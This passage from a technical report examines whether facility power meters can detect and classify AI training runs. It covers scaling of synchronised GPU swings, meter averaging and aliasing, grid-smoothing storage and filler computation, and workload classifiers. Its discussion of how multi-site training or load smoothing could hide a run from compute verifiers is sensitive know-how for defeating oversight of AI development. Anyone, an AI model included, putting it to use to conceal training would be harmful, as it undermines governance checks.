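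Training also pauses for checkpoints, which save the model to storage so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) shows that GPU power during one language model's pre-training was steady while the model trained and dropped quickly at each checkpoint. The lack of visible dips between steps could mean that communication overlapped well with arithmetic, or that the readings were too slow to catch them. Jensen and colleagues write that checkpoints, restarts and stalls interrupt large runs every few minutes, often unpredictably. This makes the interruptions hard to find by searching for a regular rhythm, but a pause of several seconds across thousands of GPUs might show up even on a meter too slow to follow the training steps.

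### Why synchronised swings grow faster

A simple model of the power of GPU number i is

P_i(t) = μ + s(t) + n_i(t)

Here μ is the average power, s(t) is the rhythm that all the GPUs share, and n_i(t) is a fluctuation that is independent on each GPU. A meter behind N GPUs reads the sum:

P_total(t) = Nμ + N s(t) + Σ n_i(t)

The shared rhythm in power draw grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, N. The independent fluctuations partly cancel, since some GPUs draw more than usual while others draw less, so their standard deviation grows only as √N. The ratio of the rhythm to the fluctuations therefore grows as N/√N = √N. With 10,000 GPUs, it is 100 times the ratio for a single GPU.

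Take Kimpson and colleagues' single A100, whose 370-watt draw changed by only about 1.5 watts (0.4%) with each step. Suppose that its other fluctuations were ten times as large (an invented figure) and that 10,000 such GPUs ran in step:

| | One GPU | 10,000 GPUs | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average power | 370 W | 3.7 MW | 10,000 times |
| Shared rhythm | 1.5 W | 15 kW | 10,000 times |
| Independent fluctuations | 15 W | 1.5 kW | 100 times |

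The rhythm is a tenth the size of the fluctuations on one GPU, but ten times their size on the cluster. Adding GPUs reduces the fluctuations relative to total power, but the rhythmic dip stays at only 0.4% of the total, so the meter still needs enough resolution to register a change that small.

The same argument applies to rhythms that come from the hardware. On single A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found a component at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second that they attribute to the card's own power management. It appears whenever the load varies, and its frequency is close to that of a slow training run. They expect it to grow only as √N across a cluster of N cards, because each card has its own controller. They haven't measured that growth, and the controllers may not be fully independent if the same training step disturbs all of them at once.

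The full factor of 100 also requires fluctuations that are truly independent. If every pair of GPUs has a small correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the summed fluctuations becomes

σ_total = σ √(N (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

where σ is the standard deviation on one GPU. With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, the rhythm gains a factor of about 10 instead of 100. Adding more GPUs would hardly help, because the gain can never exceed 1/√ρ. A correlation of 1% would be almost impossible to notice on two GPUs, so measurements on a few cards can't confirm the √N rule for a datacenter.

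Imperfect timing matters much less. Ardestani and colleagues found that power peaks on different GPUs and racks differ by milliseconds even in synchronous pre-training. If the timing offsets follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_t, the summed signal retains this share of a rhythm with frequency f:

exp(−2π²f²σ_t²)

For timing offsets of 5 milliseconds, the summed signal retains 99.95% of a rhythm at one cycle a second but only 0.7% of one at 100 cycles a second. Much of the fast detail that a current probe records at one GPU would therefore cancel out across a cluster, even if the meter were fast enough to record it, while the training cadence would remain almost unchanged.

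### How deep the dip is

The depth of the shared dip is at least as important as the number of GPUs. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu built the model of training power that Kimpson and colleagues later adapted. Each run has a base cadence f₀ between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second, and step i lasts

T_i = 1 / (f₀(1 + ξ_i))

where ξ_i is random with a standard deviation of 0.1. Power is high for 55 to 80% of the step, then falls by an average of 30% while the GPUs synchronise. Smaller random terms vary the power within and between phases. For fine-tuning, the model has a slower cadence and an 80% drop. One dominant training run accounts for 90% of the datacenter's AI power.

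A 30% drop is 75 times as deep as the ripple on the single A100. Across 10,000 GPUs drawing 370 watts each, the drop would be about 1.1 megawatts, compared with 15 kilowatts for the ripple. The drop is larger because the GPUs pause together, not because of √N.

The 30% is a parameter that Ko and Zhu chose from published measurements. They couldn't check it against a large run because datacenter owners keep such recordings private, though researchers from AWS and Meta told them that the simulated profiles matched their experience. The best published comparison comes from Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, who fine-tuned three language models on a server with eight A100s. Other figures range widely:

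| Training job | Hardware | Power during the dip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job at full load | One A100 | About 0.4% below the usual draw | Measured |
| RoBERTa | Eight A100s | 75% of rated power | Measured |
| GPT-NeoX | Eight A100s | 50% of rated power | Measured |
| Flan-T5 | Eight A100s | 20% of rated power, the same as idle | Measured |
| Large run in Ko and Zhu's model | Whole datacenter | 30% below the compute phase | Assumed |
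| Large runs described by Jensen and colleagues | Large clusters | 80 to 95% below the full load | Cited from other work |

The three models in Patel and colleagues' test had very different dips on the same eight GPUs, so the dip depends heavily on the model and its software. The assumed 30% is towards the shallow end of these multi-GPU figures, so it is a fairly cautious assumption for a detector. However, a run that overlaps communication and arithmetic well could dip by less than 30%, or for a shorter time.

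A shorter dip weakens the cadence even if its depth stays the same. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* calculates the swing for H100s that fall from 700 watts to an idle draw of 100. Including losses in the power supply, each contributes 667 watts, so 100,000 of them would swing by 66.7 megawatts. (With a 30% drop, the same calculation gives about 23 megawatts.) If the power alternates between two levels, the part of the signal that repeats exactly once per step has the amplitude

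a = (2Δp/π) sin(πd)

where Δp is the swing and d is the share of the step at high power. For d = 0.8, the amplitude is 249 watts per GPU. If better overlap shortened the pause from 20% of the step to 5%, it would fall to about 66 watts. Ordinary improvements in training software could therefore make large runs harder to fingerprint, even when nobody intends that.

### Measurements from one server to a whole datacenter

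Vercellino and colleagues report that Latif and colleagues measured a peak of 8.4 kilowatts on eight-GPU H100 servers that the manufacturer rates at 10.2 kilowatts. Latif's team trained an image classifier and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the batch size changed the power significantly. The peak shows how much power a server can draw, but not how far its power falls in each training step.

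*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence of synchrony. It shows the power draw of eight H100 servers that together trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The trace resembles a square wave, with regular drops on all eight servers at once. During the compute phases, power sometimes also dropped on just one server, probably while it waited for results from the others.

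To test how power variation grows with the size of the job, Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers with four H100s each. The standard deviation of total power rose linearly with the number of servers. This supports the N rule, because going from 2 servers to 16 should multiply synchronised variation by 8 and independent variation by only about 2.8. But the standard deviation covers the whole session, including about three minutes of start-up and the breaks for evaluating the model, so it shows that the servers' power moved together without isolating the training cadence. The largest job also had only 64 GPUs.

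The study then used its recordings to simulate a 10-megawatt datacenter running a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs for a year. The simulation advances one minute at a time, so a rhythm of about one second can't appear in it. The results are useful for planning a power supply but can't show whether a facility meter would pick up a training run.

The evidence from much larger jobs comes from the companies that run them. Choukse and colleagues published power readings from production training on racks of H100 servers, where the energy of the power swings was concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. They write that the swings grow in proportion to the number of GPUs and can reach tens of megawatts in one datacenter. Meta's 2024 report on the Llama 3 models gave the same order of magnitude. The largest of those models, Llama 3.1 405B, trained on up to 16,000 H100s with a combined rated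 power of 11.2 megawatts, so "tens of megawatts" is best read as a rough scale rather than a measured swing from that job. At Meta's newer cluster, the swings were large enough that engineers wrote software to fill the dips with extra computation.

Patel and colleagues also compared production clusters for training and for interactive inference at a large cloud provider. Power changed by up to 37.5% of provisioned capacity within two seconds in the training cluster, compared with at most 9% in the inference cluster. Individual inference servers also had high peaks, but requests arrived at different times, so the servers rarely peaked together. The row-level readings came only every two seconds, too slowly to follow a one-second training step, and 37.5% is the largest change recorded, so it may not be typical of a step. The hardware was also several generations old by 2026. The contrast between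 the clusters still fits the N and √N argument well.

These measurements are strong evidence that large synchronous runs cause large power swings. They can't be used to calculate a classifier's accuracy, because the companies normalised their data or released only short extracts, and didn't provide matching labelled recordings of inference. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) partly fills this gap with public, labelled GPU power traces of both fine-tuning and inference, sampled every 100 milliseconds.

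### Loosely synchronised training

In asynchronous training, GPUs continue with slightly outdated weights instead of waiting at every step for the latest ones. Choukse and colleagues note that this avoids the synchronised swings but can reduce the model's accuracy or make training converge less well. If the GPUs' steps drift completely out of phase, their combined fluctuations grow as √N, like any other independent fluctuations, and the advantage of scale disappears.

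Training spread over several sites is a less extreme case. Scher and Thiergart warn that it could let datacenters with around 5,000 chips each contribute to one large run. Links between distant sites are slow, so methods for this kind of training exchange data rarely. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips typically trains for about 500 steps between exchanges.

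Within a site, though, the GPUs may still synchronise at every step. A meter measuring 5,000 synchronised GPUs would still have a gain of √5,000, or about 71, compared with 100 for 10,000 GPUs. Spreading a run over distant sites should therefore do little to hide that each site is training. But it would make it much harder to tell that what look like twenty modest runs are one large run, because the sites' training steps needn't have the same timing. This is inferred from how the methods work, and a power recording of a real multi-site run would be needed to confirm it.

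### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a more immediate problem, because developers now use it routinely to train reasoning models. The model generates answers (rollouts), software scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a single training run includes a lot of inference.

Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the phases of training a 32-billion-parameter model in a fully synchronous set-up, where each update waits for the whole batch of answers. Generation took 49% of the average step, and 58% when the answers were longer. They did not measure power, but such a run probably looks like inference in about half of its windows. The cycle of generating and updating can take minutes, far longer than the steps in Ko and Zhu's model, so the ordinary training rhythm may appear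 only in bursts during the updates.

Other set-ups assign generation and training to different GPUs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the GPUs generating answers for the open model Olmo 3 drew an average of about 600 watts each, near their peak. The GPUs training the model averaged only 130 to 220 watts, because they spent much of their time waiting for new answers. Anyone who assumed that training draws more power than inference would have mislabelled both groups. The averages don't show whether the training GPUs worked in short, intense bursts, which a classifier based on timing might still recognise.

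Energy-saving software can change the power levels further. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) compared clock settings on 32 H100s that were training a 30-billion-parameter model. Fixing one clock speed for generation and a lower one for training reduced power in every phase, while the phases lasted about as long as before. This is another reason to rely more on timing than on power levels.

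A detector that recognises only pre-training could miss a lot of computation. The same paper cites an estimate that turning Olmo 3 32B into a reasoning model took 17 times as much datacenter energy as turning it into an ordinary instruction-following model, largely because of rollouts.

### Inference that keeps time

The opposite error is to mistake inference for training. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the datacenter industry, states that inference doesn't create facility-scale power patterns like those of training. This agrees with Patel and colleagues' production data, but the data came from interactive services, whose users send requests at irregular times.

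A large inference service usually consists of many independent copies of a model. Suppose that 10,000 GPUs run 1,250 copies on eight GPUs each. Swings within a copy add up fully, while those of different copies add up as a square root, so the total is

8 × √1,250 ≈ 283

times the swing of one GPU. A synchronous training run on the same hardware would reach 10,000 times, or about 35 times as much. Very large models can spread one copy over many more GPUs, which narrows the gap. But when such a copy generates text, its GPUs typically synchronise every few tens of milliseconds, which is too fast for a facility meter.

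Slower, more regular inference is harder to rule out. Kimpson and colleagues point to groups of servers that only process prompts under constant load, and to offline jobs such as running a model through many test questions. Both repeat similar forward passes and data transfers, so they may have a cycle like training's. This argument is based on how the jobs work, not on measurements.

Vercellino and colleagues did record offline inference, but only on one server with four H100s. When they submitted many prompts at once, power levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts, with pronounced dips in a few runs. Power also dropped suddenly when they sent the server a steady stream of requests for three minutes. The effect on a facility meter depends on whether such drops coincide across servers. Random arrivals would spread them out over time, but a scheduler that gives every server its next batch at the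 same moment could make them coincide.

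## What a rack or facility meter keeps and removes

A training run's power swings start at the GPUs and pass through several stages of electrical equipment before reaching a facility meter. Ordinary equipment removes the fastest changes but probably leaves swings that repeat once a second almost unchanged. Meters that average over too long a time remove more of the signal, as does the equipment that datacenters now install to protect the grid from these swings.

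### From the chip to the building's input

The first stage is the voltage regulators beside the processor. Their capacitors and inductors store enough energy to cover very brief changes in demand. Jensen and colleagues write that these circuits smooth processor events shorter than a millisecond. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage, reports that extra capacitors in the server can also smooth disturbances lasting microseconds to milliseconds before they reach the power supply. Both stages remove the kind of fine detail that distinguished networks on small boards. A one-second training step lasts a thousand times longer than a millisecond, so its rhythm passes through.

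The power supply comes next and converts the building's alternating current (AC) into direct current (DC) for the servers. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* provides the best published measurement of this stage. The company measured a power shelf, the unit that holds a rack's power supplies, in a rack of its GB200 GPUs. With the older type of power supply, the fluctuations in AC input power resembled those in the rack's consumption, so this stage seems to remove little of the swing.

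Small components can't smooth slow changes in power because they can't store enough energy. Jensen and colleagues' EasyRider prototype includes a filter made only of capacitors, inductors and resistors. It cuts a fluctuation at 1,000 hertz (cycles per second) by a factor of about 1,000, but doesn't weaken one at 1 hertz at all. They consider such filters practical only for changes lasting up to about 50 milliseconds.

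Beyond the rack, distribution units and switchboards mostly combine the power of many racks. Backup batteries (uninterruptible power supplies) store plenty of energy, but Jensen and colleagues note that they are designed to bridge power failures and don't smooth swings lasting seconds. Kimpson and colleagues therefore assume that the whole delivery path passes power through unchanged. They also consider a path that suppresses a narrow band of frequencies, which would remove the training rhythm if the rhythm fell within that band. They regard any claim about what reaches the meter as a prediction until someone measures it.

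### How averaging weakens the rhythm

A power meter usually reports the average power over a short period, called the averaging window. If that window is exactly as long as one training step, every reading includes one full high-power phase and one full low-power phase. The readings are then all the same, so even a perfectly accurate meter doesn't show the rhythm of the steps.

For a rhythm with frequency f and an averaging window of τ seconds, the share of the swing that remains is

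|H(f)| = |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Take a job that completes 0.9 steps a second. With a window of half a second, πfτ is 1.41 and its sine is 0.988, so the meter keeps 0.988 / 1.41, or about 70%, of the swing. With a window of one second, πfτ is 2.83 and its sine is 0.309, which leaves about 11%. The loss depends heavily on how long the steps are:

| Averaging window | One step every 10 s (0.1 Hz) | One step every 2 s (0.5 Hz) | 0.9 steps a second (0.9 Hz) |
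|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 s | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.5 s | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| 1 s | 98% | 64% | 11% |
| 7 s | 37% | 9% | 4% |

Averaging also changes the shape of the signal. A real training step looks more like a square wave than a smooth curve, so it has components at two, three and more times the cadence. The half-second window that keeps 70% of the swing at 0.9 Hz keeps only 11% of the component at 1.8 Hz. The averaged signal is a rounded wave that shows how often the steps repeat but little about what happens within them.

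### Why slow sampling gives the wrong frequency

A meter also has to take more than two readings per cycle to represent a rhythm correctly, or more than 1.8 readings per second for a 0.9 Hz rhythm. With fewer readings, the rhythm can appear at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing.

Suppose that a meter takes one instantaneous reading a second. Between readings, a 0.9 Hz job completes nine tenths of a step, so each reading falls a tenth of a step earlier in the cycle than the one before. After ten readings the pattern starts again, and the record shows a smooth rise and fall every ten seconds:

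|0.9 − 1| = 0.1 Hz

A detector could still find the rhythm in the record, but it couldn't determine whether the true cadence was 0.1, 0.9, 1.1 or 1.9 Hz. A job with a cadence of exactly 1 Hz would produce a constant reading.

Many instruments filter out frequencies too high for their sampling rate. This prevents false frequencies, but in a slow meter it also removes the training cadence. A meter that reports a one-second average every second weakens the cadence and shifts what remains to a false frequency. It would record the 0.9 Hz job as a ten-second rhythm with 11% of its true amplitude.

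### How other load dilutes the swing

If a 1-megawatt training job in a 50-megawatt hall has a 30% swing, the swing is 300 kilowatts, and

300 kW / 50,000 kW = 0.6%

of the hall's total power. How serious this is depends on where the meter is. The 150-megawatt Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues describe has five buildings of about 30 megawatts each, supplied by main switchboards with a capacity of about 3 megawatts. If all of the job's racks were on one fully loaded switchboard, the same 300 kilowatts would be 10% of the load there, 1% of the building's and 0.2% of the site's.

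Dilution does less damage than averaging because it leaves the swing the same size in watts. A constant measurement error doesn't hide the swing either. Meta found that its racks' power supplies consistently overstate consumption, which matters for deciding how many racks fit on a switchboard but hardly affects finding a rhythm. Coarse rounding is worse because it can hide a swing that averaging has already shrunk. If a meter rounded to the nearest 100 kilowatts (an invented figure), a 300-kilowatt swing would still show up. After a one-second average, only about 33 kilowatts of the swing would remain, and it would often not appear in the rounded readings.

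Other load also matters when it fluctuates about as fast as the training steps. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* puts cooling, networking and storage at 40 to 50% of a typical datacenter's consumption. At Meta's site, planners reserved only about a tenth of each switchboard's capacity for cooling and other mechanical equipment. Cooling demand there varies with the outdoor temperature and the season, so most of its variation is far slower than a training step and easy to filter out. Other computing jobs are harder to separate, especially smaller training runs with their own periodic power swings.

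### What installed meters record

Most meters already in datacenters are too slow to capture power swings that repeat once a second. At Meta's site, a chip in each rack's power supply sends a power reading every 100 milliseconds. A second chip applies a one-second running average, and the monitoring system logs the result only every few seconds. By the formula above, the averaging leaves 11% of a 0.9 Hz swing, and the slow logging makes the remaining swing appear at a false frequency.

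Engineers at Meta considered using power readings to trigger the software that fills power dips during training, but the readings weren't frequent enough to start and stop it in time. Jensen and colleagues write that rack telemetry can take up to a second to register a sudden change in power.

Slow readings suit the meters' usual purpose, which is to prevent overloads. One of Meta's power panels can tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes, or a 40% overload for a minute, before its breaker trips. The software that enforces Meta's power limits therefore takes a reading every second and averages over seven. Electricity companies use longer intervals, comparing planned with actual consumption over 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues.

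These records are more useful for slower patterns. When Jensen and colleagues analysed a production training trace that Choukse and colleagues had published, they found that its deepest dips came about every 22 seconds. The last two columns compare how the same equipment would handle that rhythm and a 0.9 Hz cadence:

| Readings | Averaging and interval | 0.9 Hz cadence | 22-second rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
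| Inside Meta's rack power supply | Every 0.1 s | Almost intact | Intact |
| Meta's rack log | 1 s average, every few seconds | 11% left, at a false frequency | Almost intact |
| Meta's power-limiting software | 7 s average, every second | 4% left, at a false frequency | About 84% left |
| Row meters in Patel and colleagues' cloud study | Every 2 s | At a false frequency or lost | Probably intact |
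| Electricity company's schedule | 5 to 15 minutes | Lost | Lost |

The percentages are calculated from the averaging formula, not measured. Other operators' equipment may report faster or slower than Meta's.

At Meta, the bottleneck is how the system processes and stores the readings. The power supply produces ten readings a second internally, which would be enough for most training cadences if the later stages kept them. But the operator would still control those readings, so an outside verifier would probably want its own meter. Simulations suggest that a fairly modest one could be enough, with at least two readings a second and a window of no more than half a second. Meta's engineers took faster measurements at a rack's input with an oscilloscope to check the power supplies, but found it too intrusive to install on every rack.

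### Equipment that flattens training load

Grid operators want to smooth out the regular power swings of training for reasons of their own. Generators and long transmission lines have natural frequencies at which repeated disturbances build into large oscillations, and some of these are close to the frequencies of training's power swings. Choukse and colleagues describe an oscillation that a faulty power plant in Florida set off across the grid in January 2019. The disturbance at its source was about 200 megawatts, and they warn that the synchronised part of a large training load could be much greater. A typical grid requirement might limit power fluctuations at frequencies between 0.1 and 20 Hz, nearly the whole range that a facility meter can record.

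Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that the industry first noticed the problem in 2023. Companies have since developed three main remedies, and each affects meter readings differently.

#### Energy storage in the rack

A rack can charge capacitors or batteries while its GPUs pause and draw on them while the GPUs compute. If power alternates between two levels that differ by ΔP, the energy a store needs to flatten the load completely is

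E = d(1 − d) × ΔP × T

where T is the length of a step and d is the share of it at high power.

The power supplies in NVIDIA's GB300 racks have capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU. In the company's test, the new supplies largely eliminated power swings on the AC side and lowered peak power by 30% while the rack trained a language model. The 30% figure describes only the peak, so it doesn't show how much of the periodic power pattern from training remained.

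The formula gives a rough idea of when 65 joules is enough. For example, a GPU might draw 1,200 watts, the GB200's maximum, for 80% of a one-second step. If its power falls by 30% for the rest of the step, flattening the load takes 58 joules, just within the capacity. If its power falls by 80%, flattening the load takes 154 joules. Jensen and colleagues describe the GB300's capacitors as covering only changes of up to 60 milliseconds, possibly because 65 joules would supply the full 1,200 watts for only 54 milliseconds.

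The newer Vera Rubin racks store about six times as much energy. In a post on their design, NVIDIA reports 400 joules per GPU and a reduction in peak current of up to 25%. The GPUs also monitor the capacitors' charge to flatten the load more efficiently. At the same 1,200 watts, 400 joules would cover an 80% drop in steps of up to 2.6 seconds, although a GPU that draws more power would use up the energy sooner. Racks like these could remove most of the cadence that facility-level detection relies on. They would smooth slow patterns less. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) points out that capacitor storage covers milliseconds to seconds but not minutes.

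Batteries reach further. Jensen and colleagues' EasyRider adds a battery that limits how fast the power drawn from the grid can change. With the limit in their prototype, 10% of rated power per second, the share of a swing at frequency f that passes through the battery stage is

β / √(β² + (2πf)²), with β = 0.1 per second

This leaves 1.8% of a 0.9 Hz swing, so the 300-kilowatt swing in the 50-megawatt hall would shrink to about 5 kilowatts. But 33% of a swing that repeats every 22 seconds would pass through. A verifier whose meter is upstream of such a battery might therefore learn more from slow patterns than from individual steps.

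They tested a 10-kilowatt prototype with a recorded production trace and power profiles from two old GPUs, and it stayed within the limit. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same approach, puts the cost of parts at $3,500. The design needs no change to the training software, so a datacenter could install it without knowing which jobs will run there.

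#### Limits in the GPU's firmware

NVIDIA's GB200 can limit how quickly its power rises and falls, and can keep its power above a set floor by doing useless work whenever the real job pauses. In a simulation on their production trace, Choukse and colleagues found that a floor at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%.

This method can't flatten the load completely. The floor can't be higher than 90% of rated power, and brief peaks can reach at least 110%, which leaves a range of at least 20%. The highest peaks last only about 50 milliseconds, so the swing over a whole step may be closer to 10%, or about 10 megawatts on a run that draws 100 megawatts. A swing of that size may be too much for a strict electricity company, but a suitable meter should easily detect it if the run dominates the site.

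It isn't clear how many operators will keep the feature on. Choukse and colleagues report that its durability is limited, although they call the expected lifetime reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives a service life of one to two years, depending on use, for the smoothing built into some newer NVIDIA racks, and describes it as impractical in the long term.

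#### Filler computation

Software can also fill the pauses with extra arithmetic. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and starts matrix multiplications when that activity drops. Firefly could raise power to the GPU's rated level, and it slowed training by less than 5%. Oracle has used a similar method on real training jobs.

Meta's version runs continuously and backs off when it detects it is delaying the real work. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a site-wide cluster. Meta's ordinary rack logs are too slow to show a small one-second ripple, so one may have remained. Still, this is the clearest evidence that a large, ordinary training run can lack the power swing that a facility-level detector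 is designed to detect.

The remedies also work in combination. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of datacenter power systems, treats workload changes only as a supplement to other measures. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining energy storage in the rack with smoothing on the GPU, and adding large site-wide batteries as training runs grow.

### Measuring on the chip side of the storage

Energy storage flattens the load only on the grid side. The GPUs still draw power unevenly, and NVIDIA designed the wiring inside its racks to tolerate those swings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore suggest placing a meter between the storage and the GPUs, or on the storage itself.

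The second option works because the storage has to supply exactly the difference between what the rack uses and what it takes from the grid:

P_store(t) = P_rack(t) − P_grid(t)

Suppose a rack uses 100 kilowatts for 80% of each step and 70 kilowatts for the rest, but draws a constant 94 kilowatts, the average, from the grid. The store then supplies 6 kilowatts during each compute phase and absorbs 24 during each pause. A meter on the store would record the full 30-kilowatt swing, without the large constant load that dilutes it elsewhere. The meter would need a sensor that responds to slow changes, unlike Gargiulo and Kulp's probe.

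How practical it is to measure the servers' power swings depends on where the energy storage is. A battery for the whole site leaves the swings in the building's internal wiring, so meters on rows or switchboards would still record them. Storage inside the racks requires many more meters. Meta's site has 60 main switchboards, but its 83,000 GPUs are spread over about 2,300 racks. In the GB300, the capacitors are inside the power supply, so the obvious place to measure is the DC busbar that feeds the servers. The busbars in NVIDIA's newest racks can carry up to 5,000 amperes. Baker and colleagues list designing suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved problems of verification.

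Filler computation and a power floor both change what the GPU itself draws, so the original dip is absent everywhere in the power supply and moving the meter can't recover it. A fast probe on the GPU's cable might still distinguish filler arithmetic from the training around it, but Gargiulo and Kulp recorded matrix multiplication and training only separately.

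## Classifying jobs from the records of working clusters

On a cluster in daily use, people run code that nobody prepared for an experiment, and jobs stall, crash and change from month to month. Classifiers have still scored roughly 80 to 95% with records from such clusters, but the evidence is incomplete because researchers who knew exactly what each job was had usually run it themselves, and nobody had a reliable record of what ordinary users' programs did.

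### The MIT Supercloud challenge

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a public test based on records from TX-Gaia, an MIT cluster of 224 servers with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs each. To create the labels, the researchers ran 3,430 training jobs of their own while the cluster was in normal use, and noted which neural network each job trained. The jobs fall into 26 classes, many of them closely related. Nine are versions of U-Net, a network that divides images into regions.

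Software on the cluster recorded seven readings from each GPU about every 100 milliseconds: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, free memory, used memory, two temperatures and power. Each classifier input is one minute of these readings, taken from the start, the middle or a random point of the job. Tang and colleagues' best method reduced that minute to 28 numbers, which describe how much each reading varies and how each pair of readings varies together. A random forest using these numbers correctly identified the network for 93.0% of the samples from the middle of a job and for 90 to 91% of those from random points. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

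Accuracy in the first minute was only 81.8%. Tang and colleagues suggest that loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network.

None of the 28 numbers depends on the order of the readings, so the classifier did not need to recognise patterns over time. This is encouraging for anyone with access to telemetry, but an outside power meter provides only one of the seven types of reading.

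In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) later passed 95%, the target that MIT had set for the challenge. They cut the whole record of a job into 100 or 1,000 equal parts and computed the mean or the standard deviation of each part. In the same comparison, using a single stretch of consecutive readings reached 90% at best. Their method needs the complete record, so it can't classify a job that is still running, and a verifier would want to know about a months-long training run much sooner than that.

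Both teams' scores may be too optimistic for new jobs. Many jobs used several GPUs, and each GPU's record counted as a separate example, which gave Weiss and colleagues 19,481 examples from the 3,430 jobs. Neither team mentions keeping a job's GPUs together when dividing the examples 80:20 into training and test data. If they divided them at random, then for a test example from a four-GPU job, the chance that the training data included at least one of the other three GPUs is

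1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

Those GPUs were working on the same job at the same time, so the classifier may partly have recognised the run and not just the network. Rahman and Tajdari avoided this problem by keeping all of a run's windows in either the training set or the test set.

The challenge also differs from a verifier's task because all the labelled jobs were training jobs. The scores measure how well telemetry distinguishes one network from another, but not how well it would distinguish training from inference on this cluster.

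### Recognising supercomputer programs by their power

Supercomputer operators have practical reasons to identify jobs from their power draw, including detecting misuse. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, cite a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a machine owned by the US National Science Foundation. Copos and Peisert tested whether a power sensor could identify the programs on a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, tried a similar method on one server, hoping to help a scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to machines) save energy. Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, classified a year of jobs on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

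In the table, a node is one server of a cluster:

| Study | Sensor | Job types | Result | Jobs behind one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Each GPU's own counters | 26 neural networks | 93% accuracy | One |
| Copos and Peisert | One meter for a rack of 36 nodes | 12 programs, of which 10 ran long enough to score | Average recall of 82% | One, with others added artificially; each node runs one job |
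| Köhler and colleagues | Meters at one server's wall sockets | 6 programs | Macro-F1 of 98%, or about 85% with varying settings | One |
| Karimi and colleagues | Power sensors in every node | 119 shapes of power curve | 86% accuracy | One; each node runs one job |

The 82% is the unweighted average of Copos and Peisert's results for the ten programs. Their abstract gives much better figures, a precision of up to 97% and a recall of 95%, but these are for particular programs.

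Of the four set-ups, Copos and Peisert's is the closest to a facility meter. Their sensor recorded the current for the whole rack 120 times a second, about twelve times as often as a typical facility meter. A random forest then classified the readings in eight-second segments. The programs were standard scientific benchmarks run on ordinary processors, with no GPUs or AI workloads.

The classifier recognised three programs without error, but it identified only 3% of the windows from a program called CG, which it often confused with another called EP. Copos and Peisert explain that EP draws a nearly constant current, which leaves little pattern to learn. This suggests that synchronous training, with its strong rhythm, should be among the easier workloads to recognise at a shared meter, and steady workloads among the harder.

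In those tests, each program had the rack to itself. To imitate a busy rack, Copos and Peisert added recordings of up to ten other programs to the recording of the one they wanted to find. Average accuracy fell as they added more, but they could still identify MINIFE, a demanding program, with precision and recall of about 93% when ten others were added. Precision fell more than recall, so the added programs caused more false identifications than missed ones.

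Summing recordings is reasonable here because each node runs only one job and the nodes' currents add up. However, the sum leaves out any delays that real jobs cause each other over a shared network or storage system. Köhler and colleagues point out that the sum is less reliable when several jobs run on the same machine, because they interfere with each other.

Köhler and colleagues' own experiment illustrates how much a program's settings matter. Their meters took 200 readings a second from an IBM server that ran one benchmark at a time. With fixed settings, the macro-F1 was 98%. When they used another version of the same benchmarks and varied the number of parallel threads, it was only about 85%. Results improved when they gave each thread count its own label. They could also tell the two versions apart with a macro-F1 of 88%, even though both solve the same problems. The test was small,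 with two test runs for each benchmark, but it suggests that a fingerprint belongs to a program in a particular configuration. A library of fingerprints would therefore need several entries for each program.

### A year of users' jobs at Oak Ridge

Karimi and colleagues studied jobs that Summit's users ran for their own purposes in 2021. Sensors recorded each node's power once a second. The team averaged these readings over ten seconds and over all the nodes in a job, which removes a once-a-second training cadence and leaves the slower shape of the power curve. They described this shape with 186 features, most of which count rises and falls of different sizes in each quarter of the job.

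The jobs had no labels saying what kind of program each one was, so the team used a clustering algorithm to group jobs with similar power curves. Of about 200,000 jobs, roughly 60,000 fell into 119 groups that were large and uniform enough to use. A neural network then assigned jobs outside its training data to the right group 86% of the time, or 93% when the team used only 17 of the groups.

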